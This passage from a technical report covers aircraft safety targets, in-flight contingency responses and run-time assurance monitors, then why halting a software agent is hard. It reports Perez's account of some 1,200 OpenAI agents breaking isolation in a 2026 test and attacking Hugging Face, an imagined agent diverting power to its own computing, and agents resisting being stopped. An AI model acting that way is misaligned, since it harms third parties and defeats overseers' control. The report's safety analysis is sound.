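| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, possibly a serious injury to a passenger | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
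| Catastrophic | One or more deaths, or no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |

The limits for Category Basic depend on the number of passengers, and its definitions of the two worst classes are looser. For example, a single passenger's death can count as hazardous.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident records of large aeroplanes. These aeroplanes had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all system failures together to one in ten million per flight hour. They assumed that an aeroplane had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In a fleet that flies 2 million hours a year,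 a single condition at the limit would occur on average once every 500 years, but a hundred such conditions would cause a catastrophe every five years.

No test can demonstrate such a rate directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which EASA concedes are often imprecise. A separate rule therefore requires that no single failure be catastrophic, which matches the FAA's fail-safe principle.

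Manufacturers usually satisfy both rules with redundancy. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent ones both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. But if only 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software error, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. EASA reports cases in which an error in equipment developed to the highest assurance level made every affected unit fail at once. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to search for common causes of failure, however carefully they developed the parts.

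Hidden failures weaken redundancy in another way. Suppose the second computer is a backup that can fail unnoticed, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. On average, there is about a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the first computer fails. The chance of losing both is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. This is why EASA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks in its rules. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the US certification rules for large aeroplanes partly to reduce the risk from hidden failures in critical systems, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

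Even an air taxi that meets the strictest target is less safe than an airliner. Tauszig reports simulations of flights within a city, in which aircraft that met the 10⁻⁹ target had 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The figure for cars in the EU is 2.7, for buses 0.23 and for airlines 0.06. The simulations include only random system failures, while the other figures include all causes. In conventional aviation, operational causes such as pilot error are thought to make the total about ten times as high. If the same applied to air taxis, they would have about 8 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, three times as many as cars. EASA would like a stricter target, but Tauszig explains that 10⁻⁹ is the state of the art and that smaller probabilities are hard to analyse.

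### Why car and aircraft targets are hard to compare

Car engineers classify hazards with the automotive safety integrity levels of ISO 26262, which run from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. Level D, the strictest, is for hazards that could kill, arise in common situations and are hard to control. For these, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

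The car and aircraft targets cover different events, so the tenfold gap between them does not mean that aircraft systems are ten times as reliable as those in cars. The car target applies to violations of a single safety goal, such as avoiding unintended braking, and many violations do not end in a crash. The aircraft target applies to catastrophic failures, which engineers expect to kill someone or prevent a safe landing. The car's level also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether someone can bring it under control, while aviation includes its assumptions about the crew in the severity class. In both industries, the level also determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a system, which a failure rate does not measure.

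If nobody in an automated car is ready to drive, designers can't count on a driver to control the hazard, so a fault that is tolerable in an ordinary car may need a stricter safety level. But the car can still stop, which shortens the time its remaining equipment has to work.

### How far from an airport

The rules for twin-engined airliners on long routes, known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations), turn this time into a limit on distance. Tauszig compares EASA's planning method for small aircraft to these rules. By default, the airliner has to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. An airline can get approval for 120 or 180 minutes, or longer, if it shows that its aircraft and maintenance are reliable enough.

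A rough calculation shows how more reliable engines allow longer diversions. Tauszig puts the chance that a turbine engine shuts down in flight at between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. At the higher rate, one of the two engines fails with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the other fails during a diversion of *T* hours with a probability of 10⁻⁵ × *T*. The chance of losing both is therefore 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *T* per flight hour. This is a fifth of the 10⁻⁹ limit for a one-hour diversion and three fifths for a three-hour one, and it reaches the limit at five hours. The actual approval rules are more detailed and also cover systems such as fire suppression, which must last for the whole diversion.

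During the shoulder stop described earlier, a car needs its surviving parts to work for only 16 seconds. A three-hour aircraft diversion lasts 675 times as long, so a part with the same hourly failure rate is 675 times as likely to fail before the aircraft comes to rest.

The calculation again assumes that the engines fail independently. But contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. US rules for these flights therefore generally bar airlines from doing the same maintenance work on both engines during one visit.

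## How an aircraft chooses what to do after a failure in flight

Certification ensures that a damaged aircraft can still reach a landing place, but a person or a system has to choose the place and decide when to go there. Engineers call this contingency management. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, divide it into three parts: planning a set of responses before the flight and, if necessary, during it; deciding which one fits the situation; and carrying it out. Responses range from changing speed to changing destination.

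On an airliner, the crew decides what to do after a failure. A drone flying beyond its pilot's sight may need onboard software that can decide, especially if the fault is a lost radio link. Most commercial drones in the United States still need an individual waiver for such flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA proposed a rule to make them routine, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and the law requires it to issue the final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported four days before the deadline that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. It also mentions a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Those gaps also matter for fallbacks, because a drone that diverts leaves its planned route.

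### Six responses

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) gives a medical delivery drone four emergency responses, from hovering to stopping its motors. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) uses a similar set for a NASA research drone with eight rotors. The table combines the triggers from both papers, and its last column is this report's addition.

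| Response | Typical trigger | What must still work | When the option expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A minor warning, such as one motor turning too fast on an eight-rotor drone | Everything the rest of the route needs | When the remaining energy no longer covers the route |
| Return to the start | Permanent loss of communication; a fault that leaves navigation intact | Propulsion, control, navigation | When the start is out of range |
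| Divert | The destination closes or is out of range | The same, plus up-to-date information about other sites | When the last suitable site is out of range |
| Hold | A temporary loss of an outside service; an obstacle too close ahead | Propulsion, control, a position estimate | When the remaining energy only just covers the trip to a landing site |
| Land at once | Loss of navigation; a high chance of losing control soon | Control of the descent, and some way to judge the ground below | When too little power or height remains for a controlled descent |
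| End the flight deliberately | No safe way to continue or land | A way to stop the motors, and usually a parachute | When the aircraft is too low for the parachute to open |

An aircraft that returns or diverts can land at a prepared site, as EASA's strictest category requires. The last two responses need less working equipment but give less choice over where the aircraft comes down.

### Example 1: gliding without power

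An aircraft loses all thrust at a height of 600 metres over flat ground. It glides forward at 40 m/s and sinks at 4 m/s, so it has 600/4 = 150 seconds in the air. In still air it can cover 40 × 150 = 6,000 metres. Into a headwind of 10 m/s, its speed over the ground is 30 m/s and it covers 4.5 km. With the same wind behind it, it covers 7.5 km. It can therefore reach any place within a circle of radius 6 km, centred 1.5 km downwind of where it lost thrust.

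Now suppose that the air is still and the only good landing site is 5 km directly behind. If the aircraft could reverse direction instantly, the pilot could spend 12.5 seconds deciding. By then the site would be 5.5 km away, and the aircraft would have just enough height to glide there. But a half-turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees takes about 22 seconds. Allowing for the turn, the pilot has about one second to decide, and probably less, because an aircraft sinks faster while turning.

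A site 5 km straight ahead would leave far more time, because the aircraft flies towards it while the pilot decides. Two sites at the same distance can therefore go out of reach at very different times, so a list that ranks "return" above "divert" is only a starting point.

### Example 2: circling on a battery

An electric aircraft has 20 kWh of usable energy. It needs 100 kW to cruise on its wings and 400 kW to hover on its rotors. Landing takes one minute of hover, which uses 400/60 = 6.7 kWh. The other 13.3 kWh is enough for 8 minutes of cruise.

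If the aircraft cruises at 50 m/s and circles at the same power, every minute of circling shortens its range by 3 km.

| Time spent circling | Cruise time left | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 8 min | 24 km |
| 3 min | 5 min | 15 km |
| 6 min | 2 min | 6 km |
| 8 min | 0 min | The aircraft must already be over its landing place |

Holding for a limited time can be worthwhile if something useful will happen in the meantime. If the nearest landing pad is three minutes away and closed, the aircraft can wait five minutes for it to reopen. But if the pad is still closed then, the aircraft won't have enough energy to fly anywhere farther away.

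Holding in a hover uses four times as much energy per minute as cruising, and the aircraft can hover for only two minutes before it has to start landing. A second landing attempt, with another minute of hover, would draw on the same 20 kWh and cut the cruise time from 8 minutes to 4.

A battery fault also reduces cruise time by a larger proportion than it reduces usable energy. If the aircraft loses a quarter of its usable energy, the landing still takes 6.7 kWh, so the cruise time falls from 8 minutes to 5, a loss of more than a third.

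### One flight, several answers

Ancel and colleagues built onboard software that recommends a response independently of the autopilot. About once a second, it estimates the chances of several events, such as losing navigation, the command link or control of the aircraft. Most of these events have a fixed response. The response to a loss of navigation is to land at once, and the response to a lost command link is to return to the starting point or land at a vertiport.

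For loss of control, the software also predicts where the aircraft would fall and estimates the chance that it would kill or seriously injure someone there. It then looks up the response in a table.

| Chance of losing control | Casualty chance below 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once |
| 10–50% | Continue | Vertiport or return | Vertiport or return | Land at once |
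| 1–10% | Continue | Vertiport or return | Vertiport or return | Vertiport or return |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator, or continue |

If several events require different responses at once, the software gives priority to landing immediately, then to flying to a vertiport or returning to the starting point, then to holding position, and finally to continuing the flight. Before passing on its choice, the software checks that the autopilot can carry it out in its current state.

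On 16 March 2022 the team flew the drone around a triangular route of about 1.6 km, over a partly virtual city. They had set the thresholds so that the flight would trigger several responses.

| Point | Height | Chance of losing control | Casualty chance | Other conditions | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 m | 10% | 31% | None | Return to the start |
| B | 54 m | 10% | 0% | A building just outside the 15-metre limit | Continue |
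| C | 76 m | 10% | 0% | A building about 5 metres away | Hold |
| D | 99 m | 100% | 71% | Under 120 seconds of battery; a building too close | Land at once |
| E | 96 m | 100% | 83% | As at D, and outside the permitted area | Land at once |
| F | 70 m | 100% | 84% | Low battery; a warning from one motor | Land at once |
| G | 58 m | 100% | 27% | Low battery; a building too close | Land at once |

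The simulated wind created the same chance of losing control at A and B. The recommendation changed from returning to continuing because at B the aircraft would have fallen onto a building, whose roof would have protected the people inside. A pilot who planned only one response for strong wind would have missed this difference.

The recommendation at D is more questionable. The drone must land immediately whenever its chance of losing control exceeds 50%, regardless of what is below or how close a better site is. Point D was about 420 metres from point A, near the start of the flight. At 10 m/s, the drone could have flown back to A in 42 seconds and then descended at 3 m/s in another 33. If the battery had nearly two minutes left, the drone could probably have returned and avoided landing in a crowded area. But Ancel and colleagues note that their battery estimate still needed calibration,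 and landing early is safer when the estimate is unreliable.

The team also tested the risk model on the ground in 92 simulated cases. The first round exposed a design error, and after they corrected it, the model passed all the cases. During the flight, they did not send the commands to the autopilot, so the results show which responses the software would recommend but not how well the aircraft would carry them out.

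### Finding somewhere to land in a city

Landing at once is safer if the aircraft can avoid the worst places. Guerin and colleagues studied a 7-kg drone that carries equipment such as defibrillators across a city at 120 metres. If it lost all lift, it would hit the ground at 48.5 m/s after about five seconds.

In one ranking of possible outcomes by severity, roads are the worst places for a drone to land, because causing a road accident could kill several people, while hitting a pedestrian could kill one. A parachute would reduce the likely harm to a pedestrian from death to a slight injury. It would help drivers much less, because they might still crash if a drone came down in front of them on a busy road.

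This creates a problem under SORA, a set of international guidelines from 2019 for assessing the risk of drone operations. Under SORA, a drone's risk class can be lowered by reducing the risk on the ground in three ways: staying away from people, softening the impact, and having an emergency plan. Guerin and colleagues conclude that none would lower this drone's class, because it has to fly over people, a parachute doesn't prevent road accidents, and an accident on a busy road would happen before an emergency plan could help. Its makers would therefore have to demonstrate very high reliability for the whole operation, which might be too expensive.

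The researchers propose that regulators also give credit for an emergency landing system that chooses a landing site in flight. At a minimum, the system should avoid busy roads, leave enough distance for the parachute to drift, and avoid people unless the drone has a proven way to soften the impact. For more credit, its makers would also have to account for bad weather and single failures. If the system uses machine learning, any assurance level above the lowest would also require a monitor that checks its output during the flight.

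Their prototype uses a neural network to label each part of a camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on, and then proposes a landing zone away from roads and cars. The monitor examines only that zone. It runs a modified version of the network ten times, each time with a random half of certain neurons switched off. If the results vary widely, the network is uncertain. For each pixel the monitor requires

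*mean road score + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 0.125*

The limit is one eighth because the network chooses among eight categories and a random guess would give each that score. If the zone fails the check, the drone tries another or, if there is no time, ends the flight.

The researchers' graphics processor took less than 5 seconds to check one zone and more than a minute to check a whole image. The gliding aircraft in the first example would lose 240 of its 600 metres of altitude in a minute.

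Guerin and colleagues present results for two images. The network did reasonably well on the first, which came from the same collection as its training data, but clearly failed on the second, a photograph taken at sunset. The monitor flagged large parts of the road that the network had missed, but the researchers concede that it also failed to flag many areas containing roads. They give no error rate and call for a quantitative study. The safety analysis is more useful because it explains why a parachute alone is not enough and what a landing system would have to achieve.

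### Written rules or a learned policy

An aircraft with a list of possible responses also needs a rule for choosing among them. Engineers can write the rule themselves or have a computer learn one by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Alvarez and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of up to 100 air taxis flying at once among 29 vertiports in the New York area. Each aircraft started with 20 to 250 kWh of energy and could encounter wind, no-fly zones, a failing battery, or an area where poor navigation might make it lose control.

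Under the written rules, an aircraft reroutes if its energy won't cover the rest of the trip, or if the risk ahead or at the destination is too high. The first choice is a route through the existing network of helicopter corridors. If there is none, the next choice is a direct path to the nearest vertiport.

The learned policies either make small changes of heading or follow the planned route. In training, a policy gained 1 point if the aircraft reached its destination and half a point if it reached another vertiport, and lost 2 points if the aircraft ran out of energy. Returning to the start for a good reason earned half a point, but doing so when the aircraft could have flown safely to its destination brought a small penalty. Other penalties discouraged flying through hazards or crashing in crowded areas.

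| Method | Aircraft that reached a vertiport |
|---|---|
| First learned policy | 95.2% |
| Second learned policy | 91.6% |
| Written rules | 76.1% |
| No intervention | 46.2% |

Most of the gap came from loss of control, which affected 21.8% of aircraft under the written rules but only 0.07% under the first learned policy. When the researchers made the written rules more cautious, more aircraft ran out of energy on long detours.

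Alvarez and colleagues deliberately placed the dangerous area where most of the traffic would meet it, so these percentages are not forecasts for real air taxis. The written rules were also fairly simple and had little information about distant hazards, so better rules might narrow the gap. Results also depend on starting energy. In an earlier version of the simulation, described in *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023), up to 94% of aircraft reached their destination without any intervention at the highest energy setting, but only about 46% did at the lowest.

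The earlier version included a command to land at once, but the 2024 version does not. The learned policies can return, divert or continue, but they cannot choose a controlled landing away from a vertiport. That option might have helped some of the aircraft that ran out of energy.

Training required 798 million simulated flights, or 266 million flight hours. When the researchers introduced the dangerous areas, one policy lost some of what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They reduced the problem by training the policy on a larger store of past experience. Even the finished policies sometimes produced odd routes that might be unsuitable for real operations.

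The better results are hard to turn into a certified system. Even 266 million simulated hours is only about a quarter of the billion hours in the target for catastrophic failures, and those hours are useful evidence only if the simulation is accurate. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies remain difficult to assure for safety-critical use, and that engineers would also have to verify the simulator.

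### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets complex software fly the aircraft, with a monitor that can switch to a simpler backup controller to prevent an accident. Fenn and colleagues examined a similar arrangement. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly before the flight, so they do not have to prove that the complex software is always right.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out an architecture for such systems. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers fully test and analyse software before it flies. ASTM intends it partly for off-the-shelf products whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace processes. The previous version was for unmanned aircraft, but the current title refers to aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues,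 who include specialists from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

NASA commissioned *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a case study that applies the idea to the automatic landing system of a hypothetical electric air taxi with a pilot and four passengers. A complex controller automates most of the landing. If it is about to violate a safety requirement, a monitor switches to a simpler controller that leaves more of the work to the pilot.

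The backup therefore depends on a highly trained pilot. Peterson and colleagues expect air taxi companies to employ such pilots at first and later replace them with people with much less training. The simpler controller would then no longer be an adequate backup. The researchers plan to use the early years to collect data on the complex software, which could help to certify it on its own.

They also counted the tasks needed to develop and check the software. Run-time assurance reduced the number from 880 to 848, less than 4%. For a higher level of confidence, the number fell from 1,024 to 983. The savings could be much larger when a company updates the complex controller, because it can leave the monitor and backup unchanged. In one scenario, an update needed up to seven times fewer tasks. But these counts don't reflect how difficult each task is. Peterson and colleagues found that defining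 when the monitor should switch takes substantial effort, and they recommend further work to measure that effort.

### Switching early enough

A monitor that waits until the aircraft is unsafe has waited too long. An aircraft has momentum, and the backup needs time and space to recover. Peterson and colleagues therefore define three regions, one inside another:

- In the Type I region, the aircraft is safe now, with some margin for errors in measurement.
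- In the Type II region, the backup could take over and bring the aircraft to a stable condition within a set time, without leaving the Type I region on the way.
- In the Type III region, the aircraft will still be in the Type II region at the monitor's next check, whatever the complex controller does before then.

The monitor switches to the backup as soon as it detects that the aircraft is outside the Type III region. At that moment the aircraft is still in the Type II region, so recovery is possible.

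Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a building at 20 m/s and must stay at least 10 metres away from it. The backup can brake at 4 m/s² and takes half a second to engage, during which the speed stays constant. The monitor checks every half second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates towards the building at 4 m/s² until the next check.

| Region | Calculation | Minimum distance from the building |
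|---|---|---|
| Type I | Safety margin | 10 m |
| Type II | 10 m margin + 10 m to engage + 50 m to brake | 70 m |
| Type III | 10.5 m until the next check, then 11 m to engage + 60.5 m to brake from 22 m/s + 10 m margin | 92 m |

The monitor must switch to the backup once the aircraft is less than 92 metres from the building. If it waited until 10 metres, the aircraft would hit the building at about 18 m/s, even if the backup engaged instantly. The monitor must switch earlier if it checks less often. With a check every two seconds, it would have to switch at 170 metres.

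Ancel and colleagues used a device called Safeguard, which applies a similar idea to the edge of the permitted flight area. It continuously predicts where the aircraft would land if it lost all power. It issues its most serious warning early enough that the aircraft would still fall inside the boundary if the flight ended at that moment. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 15 m/s and a height of 104 metres would travel about 69 metres horizontally while falling, so the warning has to come at least that far from the edge. Safeguard normally ends the flight, but in these tests the team had it recommend a landing instead.

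A monitor with an earlier boundary more often interrupts a controller that would have been fine. Balachandran and Atkins, in *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, account for this in a watchdog for take-offs. Their method calculates in advance whether the watchdog should take control in each situation, and penalises both unsafe states and unnecessary switches, which can confuse the pilot. The watchdog gives control back once the danger has passed, whereas ISO's rules do not allow a car that has begun a minimal risk maneuver to resume its trip by itself.

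The monitor and the backup can also fail. If they rely on the same faulty sensor as the complex controller, the monitor may not notice the problem, or the backup may make it worse. Peterson and colleagues therefore require engineers to look for such common causes and to check that switching creates no new hazard.

A successful switch to the backup does not necessarily end the emergency. Peterson and colleagues require the backup to bring the aircraft to a stable, safe condition, which need not be on the ground. The pilot or the software may therefore have to choose a response again.

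## What stopping does to a software agent's unfinished work

When a monitor takes control from an aircraft's main controller, a backup flies the aircraft. A software agent usually has no backup, so stopping it ends the program. How safe that is depends on what the agent had already started and on what people mean by "stop".

### Four things called stopping

Suppose the agent has paid twenty of forty supplier invoices, and the bank has executed fifteen of those payments and will send the other five that evening. Someone who wants to stop the agent could mean any of four things by "stop".

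| Meaning of "stop" | In the invoice run | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the computation | The agent's program or its model stops running | Five payments that still go out that evening |
| Refuse new actions | The bank rejects the agent's login | The same five payments, and an agent that may try another route |
| Cancel actions already sent | The bank withdraws the five queued payments | Fifteen completed payments |
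| Undo effects | The suppliers send the money back | Fees, delays and whatever the suppliers did in the meantime |

"Shutdown" usually means ending the computation, which doesn't cancel or reverse the payments. The company needs the bank's help before the evening to withdraw the five in the queue, and the suppliers' consent to recover the other fifteen.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains why halting a software agent in one place rarely stops it completely. A language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into payments or messages. The two often run on different firms' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system: the model, the connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. If the model stops, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already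 issued. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may retry or use another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to find out what happened.

A halted agent can leave behind scheduled jobs, rented servers and access keys that it set up for itself. Anyone who holds one of these keys can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Helper agents that the halted agent started may also keep running.

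According to Perez, in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Halting any one agent would have left the others running. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents' actions on its own systems, but it could not shut the agents down.

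### Moving a customer database

Suppose an agent moves a million customer records from an old database to a new one while the company stays open. Customers change 100 records a minute through ten application servers, which share the work equally. The agent copies the records at 20,000 a minute and brings the copy up to date. It then redirects new writes by switching the servers to the new database one at a time. Finally, it verifies the new copy and deletes the old one.

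| When the halt comes | What it leaves | Does waiting make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through copying | A complete old database in use, and half a copy that nobody uses | Hardly |
| After four of ten servers have switched | Two databases in use, neither complete | Yes, every minute |
| After all ten have switched | A new database in use but unverified, and an ageing old one | Slowly, because going back gets harder |
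| During verification | The same, with no verdict on the copy | Slowly |
| Halfway through deletion | A new database in use, and half of the old one | Hardly, if the new copy is good |

Stopping during copying does little harm by itself, but it can mislead whoever takes over the work. Copying takes 50 minutes, during which customers change about 5,000 records. If the changes fall at random, about half of them affect records that the agent has already copied. If the agent stops just before it updates those copies, the new database holds a million records and looks finished, but switching the company over to it would lose about 2,500 changes.

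Stopping after only four of the ten servers have switched is much worse. Those four now send a total of 40 changes a minute to the new database, while the other six send 60 to the old one. After an hour, 2,400 changes exist only in the new database and 3,600 only in the old. A customer who updates an address through one server may see the previous address through another. To merge the two databases, someone has to decide which version is right wherever a customer's record changed in both.

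The agent reaches its commit point when it switches the first server. From then until it has switched the tenth, going on is safer than stopping, provided that it is still switching them correctly. After that, stopping is fairly safe again, whereas an aircraft that passes V1 on the runway is committed until it lands. Deleting the old records is not the commit point, even though nobody can undo it without a backup, because a commit point depends on the danger of stopping, and a halt halfway through deletion does little harm. If the new copy is good, the company no longer needs the old records, and if it is bad, the halt saves half of them.

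The switch should therefore run without interruption, and the deletion should wait until someone has checked the copy.

### Transactions, checkpoints and sagas

The dangerous interval exists because the agent switches ten servers separately. If all ten looked up the database's address in one shared setting, the agent could switch them with a single change, and a halt could not leave only some of them switched.

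Databases offer the same protection for groups of changes. An atomic transaction is a set of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. To move €100 between two accounts, a program subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the program dies after the subtraction, the database never receives the instruction to commit the transaction, so it discards the subtraction.

Transactions work well inside one database. Across several, a coordinating program commonly waits until every database has confirmed that it is ready, then tells them all to commit. If somebody kills the coordinator after the databases have confirmed but before they receive the decision, they can neither commit nor cancel. They keep the affected records locked, so one halted program can block others that are working normally. Locks also make transactions a poor fit for tasks that last hours, and suppliers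 and email recipients don't take part in them.

A checkpoint is a saved note of the agent's progress. If the agent saves one after every 10,000 records, a halt during copying loses at most 30 seconds of work. Checkpoints are less reliable for actions in the outside world. An agent that stops after paying an invoice, but before recording the payment, will pay it again when it restarts. One remedy is to give every payment a unique number, so the bank can reject the duplicate.

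For longer tasks, engineers use a saga, a chain of small transactions in which each step has a compensating action. A travel agent's program might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If it can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. This only roughly restores the original state, because the airline may keep a fee and another traveller may have missed the last room.

A saga also needs a running program to carry out the compensating actions. If that program is the agent itself, killing it halfway through booking a trip can leave a flight and a hotel booked with no program to cancel them. The list of completed steps, and a program that can act on it, must therefore be kept outside the agent.

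### Emails and trades

Nobody can roll back a sent email, because the recipient already has it. A correction or an apology is a compensating action, and it works only as far as the recipient cooperates.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for agents. After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It combines these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and an agent that reaches the last level stays there. In 357 runs of an agent in a simulated environment, the risk of a violation depended heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

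The 85% probably overstates real leaks, because the monitor classifies actions mostly by which tool the agent used and cannot detect whether an email contained anything confidential. Its formula for reversibility also uses only the latest action, so an agent that sends a harmless email and then edits a file counts as reversible again, although the email is still in someone's inbox.

A trade normally can't be rolled back either, because it also binds the other party. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake, the owner can sell them, but that is a second trade at the market price by then. If the price has fallen to $47, the owner loses $3,000.

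### What happens if the agent does nothing

The risk of halting an agent depends largely on what happens while it is inactive.

| Inaction is | Example | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Drafting text | The draft waits |
| Costly | A half-finished migration | Errors build up, but people can usually repair them later |
| Dangerous | Controlling a physical process, or holding an open market position | The process or the market keeps moving with nobody responding |

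The same agent can move between these classes within minutes, so a label fixed before the task begins can be wrong for part of it. A trading agent that owns nothing is harmless to halt. If it has just bought $10 million of shares and their price falls 5% while it is switched off, its owner loses $500,000. The invoice agent is harmless to halt before payments fall due, but costly to halt once suppliers start charging for delays.

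An agent can also be dangerous both to halt and to leave running. Perez imagines one that diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Someone has to halt it, but the harm continues for the days the plants take to recover.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program that sent orders to the market. The program used no AI, but it acted faster than its operators could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

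In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the function, so it no longer stopped and kept sending orders.

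For 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight had several chances to limit the damage:

- Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.
- Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block new orders.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the program, so technicians looked for the cause while it went on trading.
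- In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function there too.

Going back to an earlier version, a standard remedy for faulty software, made things worse here because the earlier version contained the fault.

When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. These positions had grown by an average of $148 million a minute, and Knight lost over $460 million on them, about 7% of their combined value. Assuming steady growth and the same percentage loss, stopping after five minutes would have cut the loss to about $50 million.

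That rough estimate shows what a fast stop could have been worth. A stop would still have left Knight with shares to sell and others to buy back. The SEC concluded that the firm had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, which also paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

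### Shutting down in sequence

Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption. An escalator has a simple stop. The danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe. A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown, because cutting the power at once can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. A railway needs a networked stop, because stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern British train between stations, the driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

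AI agents are Perez's fourth kind. Several firms each control part of the system, but none can stop all of it, and the agent may work against attempts to stop it.

A process plant is the closest comparison for an agent's half-finished work. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and a badly timed power cut can lead to a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Engineers therefore decide the order of shutdown in advance and build in layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement still crosses a set limit, sensors and valves shut the plant down automatically, and relief valves and physical containment back them up. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the process towards its safe state.

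US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and even a court that halts work at a dangerous site must allow people to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner". An international machinery standard likewise distinguishes cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop first and then cutting the power.

The layers can still fail. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators misread several alarms, and a gas release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators found malicious software that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi plant, but only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down.

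A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes fed by a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, nothing maintained the pressure in the air brakes. The air slowly leaked out, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

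For the database migration, a sequenced shutdown might stop accepting new tasks, finish or reverse the switch between databases, cancel scheduled jobs, revoke the agent's keys and only then end the program. Revoking the keys first would leave the migration stuck between two databases. The comparison with a plant is limited because plant engineers know the process before it starts and can define its safe state in advance, while a user may give a general-purpose agent a task that nobody has analysed.

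### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied real cases using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213.

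In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
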